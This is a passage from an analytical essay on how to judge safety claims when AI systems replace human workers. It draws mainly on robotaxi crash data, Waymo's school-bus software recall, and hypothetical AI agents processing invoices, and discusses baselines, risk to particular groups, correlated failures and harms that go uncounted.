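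The difference can decide whether a system passes. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and the rate falls by 3 per cent a year as new cars with automatic braking replace old ones. A robotaxi with a steady rate of 3.5 is safer than today's drivers, but the human rate drops below 3.5 in the fifth year and below 3 by the tenth. Comparing the robotaxi only with today's drivers would overstate what it contributes, unless its software improves at least as fast as the human rate falls. If conditions are getting worse, a fixed baseline understates the contribution instead. A clinic whose waiting list grows every month would undervalue a chatbot by comparing it with this month's wait.

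*Circular A-4* also advises agencies to consider more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice makes a significant difference to the result. This applies to the clinic if nobody knows whether its funders will pay for more therapists. With little new money, perhaps 20 per cent of patients would see a therapist within two months, and 26 per cent would recover without the chatbot. With more money, those figures might be 70 and 41 per cent. With the chatbot, 35 per cent recover, which is 9 points better than the first baseline and 6 points worse than the second. Reporting both comparisons shows readers that the decision depends on the budget. Averaging them would show only a small benefit and hide that dependence.

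More baselines aren't always better, because a developer that published ten could highlight whichever made its product look safest. Each baseline should describe something that could plausibly happen or a standard somebody is entitled to, and the developer should choose them before it sees the results.

"Someone else would deploy it anyway" is also a forecast of this kind, though people often treat it as obvious. Even when it is right, it can justify much less than it seems to. Suppose a company's chatbot would lead to 100 serious injuries a year. If the company holds it back, a rival will release an equally dangerous one 18 months later, and 80 per cent of the would-be users will adopt that instead. Over three years, releasing the chatbot leads to 300 injuries, while holding it back leads to 120 (1.5 years × 80 a year). The company was right that someone else would deploy, but its release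 still leads to 180 additional injuries, 60 per cent of the 300.

To use this argument, a developer would have to estimate how soon a rival would arrive, how dangerous its system would be, and how many people would use it. Past releases provide some evidence on timing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts delaying the company's Mythos model among its sacrifices for safety. Investigators could check how long rivals then took to offer something comparable, and whether Anthropic's customers left in the meantime. The claim that holding back achieves nothing would be more plausible if rivals took a few weeks than if they took much longer.

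How people use the time also matters. RAND's researchers counted the deaths that better cars could have prevented in each year of waiting. For a model that can find security flaws, a similar count would have to include the flaws that software companies could fix before attackers get the same ability. An eighteen-month delay could be very valuable, but only if companies use it for repairs.

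## What a favourable average leaves out

Even when an AI system beats a sensible baseline and the evaluators measured both properly, the average can leave out things that matter to the decision. The system may harm different people, or people may use it far more than whatever it replaced. Its failures may come all at once, and it may do harm that nobody counts as an error. Robotaxis are a good test of these problems because their average is so favourable.

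### Who gets hurt

Comparing crash rates requires mileage data, which most robotaxi companies don't publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types in robotaxi crashes with the mix in human drivers' crashes.

The data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies must file with the US regulator, NHTSA. The data on human crashes come from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024, so Jang could use only 828 of the 2,450 incidents in the company reports. A language model read each company's description and sorted the crash into the federal categories. Jang then removed minor incidents in two separate ways. One method kept only crashes with an injury, a tow or an inflated airbag, and the other kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Jang counted a difference from human crashes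 only if it appeared under both methods.

Two differences passed this test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). Driverless cars also seldom ran into the car in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they did so about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them.

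The result for turning crashes is the less certain of the two because it depends on how the language model classified them. A rougher count, made without the model from recorded movements, supported the result in some versions of the comparison but not in others. The companies' wording also affected the model's classifications. In 26 crashes the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, so Jang used the contact points for the rear-end result.

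A group can make up a larger share of crashes even when fewer of its members are hit. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 10 of which involve pedestrians, while robotaxis have 30 over the same distance, 6 of which involve pedestrians. The pedestrian share has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but the number of pedestrian crashes has fallen from 10 to 6. To tell whether the risk to pedestrians has risen, we need to compare rates, and Waymo's suggest that it hasn't. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That is a reduction of about 92 per cent, larger than the 82 per cent it reports for all injury crashes.

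Jang's data show one way that an average could improve without helping pedestrians. An empty driverless car has nobody inside to injure, but it is no less dangerous to somebody crossing in front of it. Of 167 driverless crashes, 28 per cent injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap.

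### Whether a lower total justifies moving the risk

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that reducing total harm does not justify moving risk onto pedestrians or children. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but in which every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thinks people might reject it even though it saves 900 lives on balance.

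Much of this argument is a prediction that the public won't accept such a trade. There is also an argument from fairness, which is clearer in Koopman's later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* He imagines robotaxis that remove all risk of death for their affluent passengers but triple it for poorer pedestrians. The people who bear the added risk are not the ones who benefit. Koopman proposes treating safety as a set of separate requirements, so that doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. An automated car must be at least as safe as human drivers overall, and it must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group.

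The reply is that refusing the trade leads to more deaths. In Goodall's example, rejecting the vehicle saves 100 pedestrians and kills 1,000 car occupants, whose deaths matter just as much even though nobody will know which occupants the vehicle would have saved. If the automated vehicles were already on the road, hardly anyone would propose returning to human drivers and accepting 900 more deaths a year. A rule that no group may become worse off treats today's distribution of risk as something people are entitled to, although nobody chose it.

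Delay does harm in practice too. In June 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars had had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and by September its estimate had risen to 841. If those figures are roughly right, suspending the service for three months would have led to well over 100 more injury crashes, assuming people had driven the same miles instead.

The reply is hard to answer if the extra pedestrian deaths are unavoidable, but often they won't be. If the vehicle in Goodall's example hits pedestrians because it takes corners too fast, its developer can slow it down at corners and still save nearly all of the 1,000 lives. Koopman and Widen are especially concerned about patterns like this, which a company could fix at reasonable cost. Comparing the fleet only with human drivers leaves out a better option, which is to run the same fleet with the fault repaired.

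A safety case should report the harm to each group separately (passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, children, road workers) and compare it with the harm human drivers cause that group. It should also give the number of injuries expected at the human rate, because small groups produce little data. If human drivers would be expected to injure two children near school buses over the same distance, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 14 per cent chance of injuring none.

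### More use

Heavier use can outweigh a lower error rate, as it did when the invoice firm's volume doubled. Say a city's taxi drivers cover 10 million miles a year and have 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 40 crashes a year. Robotaxis replace them and have 2 per million, but because they are cheap, they drive 30 million miles a year. That makes 60 crashes a year, 50% more than before, even though the crash rate has halved.

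Whether the city has become more dangerous depends on how people used to travel the other 20 million miles. The totals below include the taxis' 40 crashes.

| What the extra 20 million miles replaced | Injury crashes before | Injury crashes after |
|---|---|---|
| Private cars, at 4 per million miles | 120 | 60 |
| Trains, at 0.2 per million miles | 44 | 60 |
| Nothing, because the trips are new or the cars are empty | 40 | 60 |

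Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, worry that robotaxis could draw passengers away from trains. A robotaxi as safe as a human-driven car is still far more dangerous than public transport, and a train service that loses passengers may also lose its funding. Empty driving also matters. Streetsblog SF (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

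Koopman would rather count deaths per head of population than deaths per mile. That captures the extra travel, but it also counts against any service that lets people go out more. If somebody who can't drive takes a robotaxi to hospital, the trip adds a little risk but may well be worth it.

A safety case should give the rate, forecast how much people will use the system, explain what that use will replace, and multiply the rate by the forecast. It should also state the level of use at which the developer will redo the calculation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), for example, links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. A fault that appears once a year in today's fleet would then appear about five times a year, even if no car had become less safe.

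### Failing together

Two hypothetical companies each run 1,000 AI agents. Each agent at the first company makes a serious error on 0.1 per cent of days, independently of the others. The agents at the second company share a weakness, so they all make a serious error on the same 0.1 per cent of days.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any error | 37% | 99.9% |
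| Worst day in a year | Usually 4 to 6 errors | 1,000 errors in about 3 years out of 10, otherwise none |

The expected harm is equal only if an error does the same damage however many others happen that day. Suppose the errors are wrong payments, and each company's staff can reverse 20 a day before the money is gone. The first company will almost certainly never make more wrong payments in a day than its staff can reverse, but the second will eventually lose 980 payments in a single day.

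The second company also learns much less from testing. A one-year trial gives each company 365,000 days of agent work, but the second company has only 365 independent observations, because its agents all succeed or fail together. It has a 69 per cent chance of seeing no errors. If it saw none and treated every agent's day as separate evidence, it would conclude that its error rate was almost certainly below one in 100,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000.

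In 2025, Waymo's cars all started making the same new mistake because of one software release. Human workers don't do that, though they aren't fully independent either, since a snowstorm or a public holiday affects many drivers at once.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and of no collisions.

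The fault mattered only when a car met a stopped school bus, so the cars didn't all fail on one day. Network failures more closely resemble the second company's bad day. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that were stranded together, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because one repair fixes every copy. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident on 22 September. The update itself took less than two weeks to reach the whole fleet. No school district could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly or uniformly.

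This repair may not have been enough, though. Waymo said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

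At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Changing the software's priorities around buses would not have prevented that. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car was no worse than the traffic around it.

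Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could therefore be true even if the repair was incomplete. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give those rates. Waymo has replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

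Other faults have affected most of the fleet. Waymo recalled two generations of its system after an empty car encountered an impassable flooded road in April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

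Releasing new software to a few cars first would limit the damage from a shared fault, but it might not reveal the fault. If Waymo had given the August release to only 5 per cent of its cars, those cars would probably have received at most one citation over the same seven weeks. A company could also run two different systems so that its cars or agents don't all fail together, but then some of them would be using the worse system.

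A safety case for a fleet of identical copies should state what the copies share, including software, networks and remote staff. It should estimate how many copies could fail on the same day, and how long the developer would need to notice and withdraw a bad release. After a repair, it should give the failure rate since the repair as well as the date the last copy received it.

### What the driver used to prevent

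The harms so far at least appear in someone's records as crashes, citations or wrong payments. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, are concerned with harm that crash rates miss altogether. Both used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They argue that a human driver was a safeguard as well as a risk, and that robotaxi companies removed both. They give four examples of what can go wrong:

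- Stalled cars get in the way of emergency services. One Waymo car held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and moved it.
- Some passengers can't look after themselves. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called 911 about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out of the car.
- Passengers may have no safe way out of trouble. The car usually stops and waits for remote support, even if the danger is a person standing outside.
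- Nobody in the car is watching the street. A burglar used a robotaxi as a getaway car, and there was no driver to notice.

Some of this harm may come from the same behaviour that keeps the crash rate low. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer things but block more fire engines. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department had recorded 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which had definitely injured anyone. They also point out that ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle safety, defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Under that definition, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance by stopping as its engineers intended is not a hazard, because it has not malfunctioned. Similarly, hard braking can prevent a crash but hurt the people inside. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten,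 Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

Crash rates also leave out harm that robotaxis prevent. *Lyft reports over 4,000 sexual assaults between 2017 and 2019* (Logan, 2021) describes a danger that a crash comparison between Lyft's drivers and robotaxis would miss. A robotaxi has no driver, so no driver can assault a passenger or be assaulted by one. Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many riders, especially women, say they feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. Nobody can tell from crash data whether counting the omitted harms would favour the human driver or the robotaxi.

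Finding out would require both kinds of service to record the same incidents in the same way. Yarin and Anand want an agreed set of categories first, since nobody can count a harm without defining it. The 99 emergency calls, for example, can't show which service is safer without the number of trips and a count of how often taxi drivers call for help or simply wake a sleeping passenger.

Office workers prevent harm outside their assigned tasks too. The invoice firm's clerks make 6 costly errors per 10,000 invoices and its AI agent makes 4. Suppose the clerks also notice things that approving invoices doesn't require, such as a manager's brother-in-law winning every contract, or rent for a warehouse the firm left last year. If this prevents 3 equally costly losses per 10,000 invoices and the agent prevents none, the firm loses money 7 times per 10,000 with the agent and 6 times with the clerks.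 The agent still has the better error rate. (The clerks may also do harm that nobody counts, such as stealing, which would favour the agent.)

Losses that a clerk prevents usually leave no record, so the firm would have to look for them while it still has clerks. It could ask the clerks to write down, for a few months, everything they question or report beyond the required checks. It could plant some suspicious but correctly completed invoices and see whether the clerks and the agent notice them. It could give the agent to one department and have auditors compare that department's losses with the others'. The safety case should then list what the clerks were preventing, what will prevent it once they have gone, and which of these the firm has not measured.
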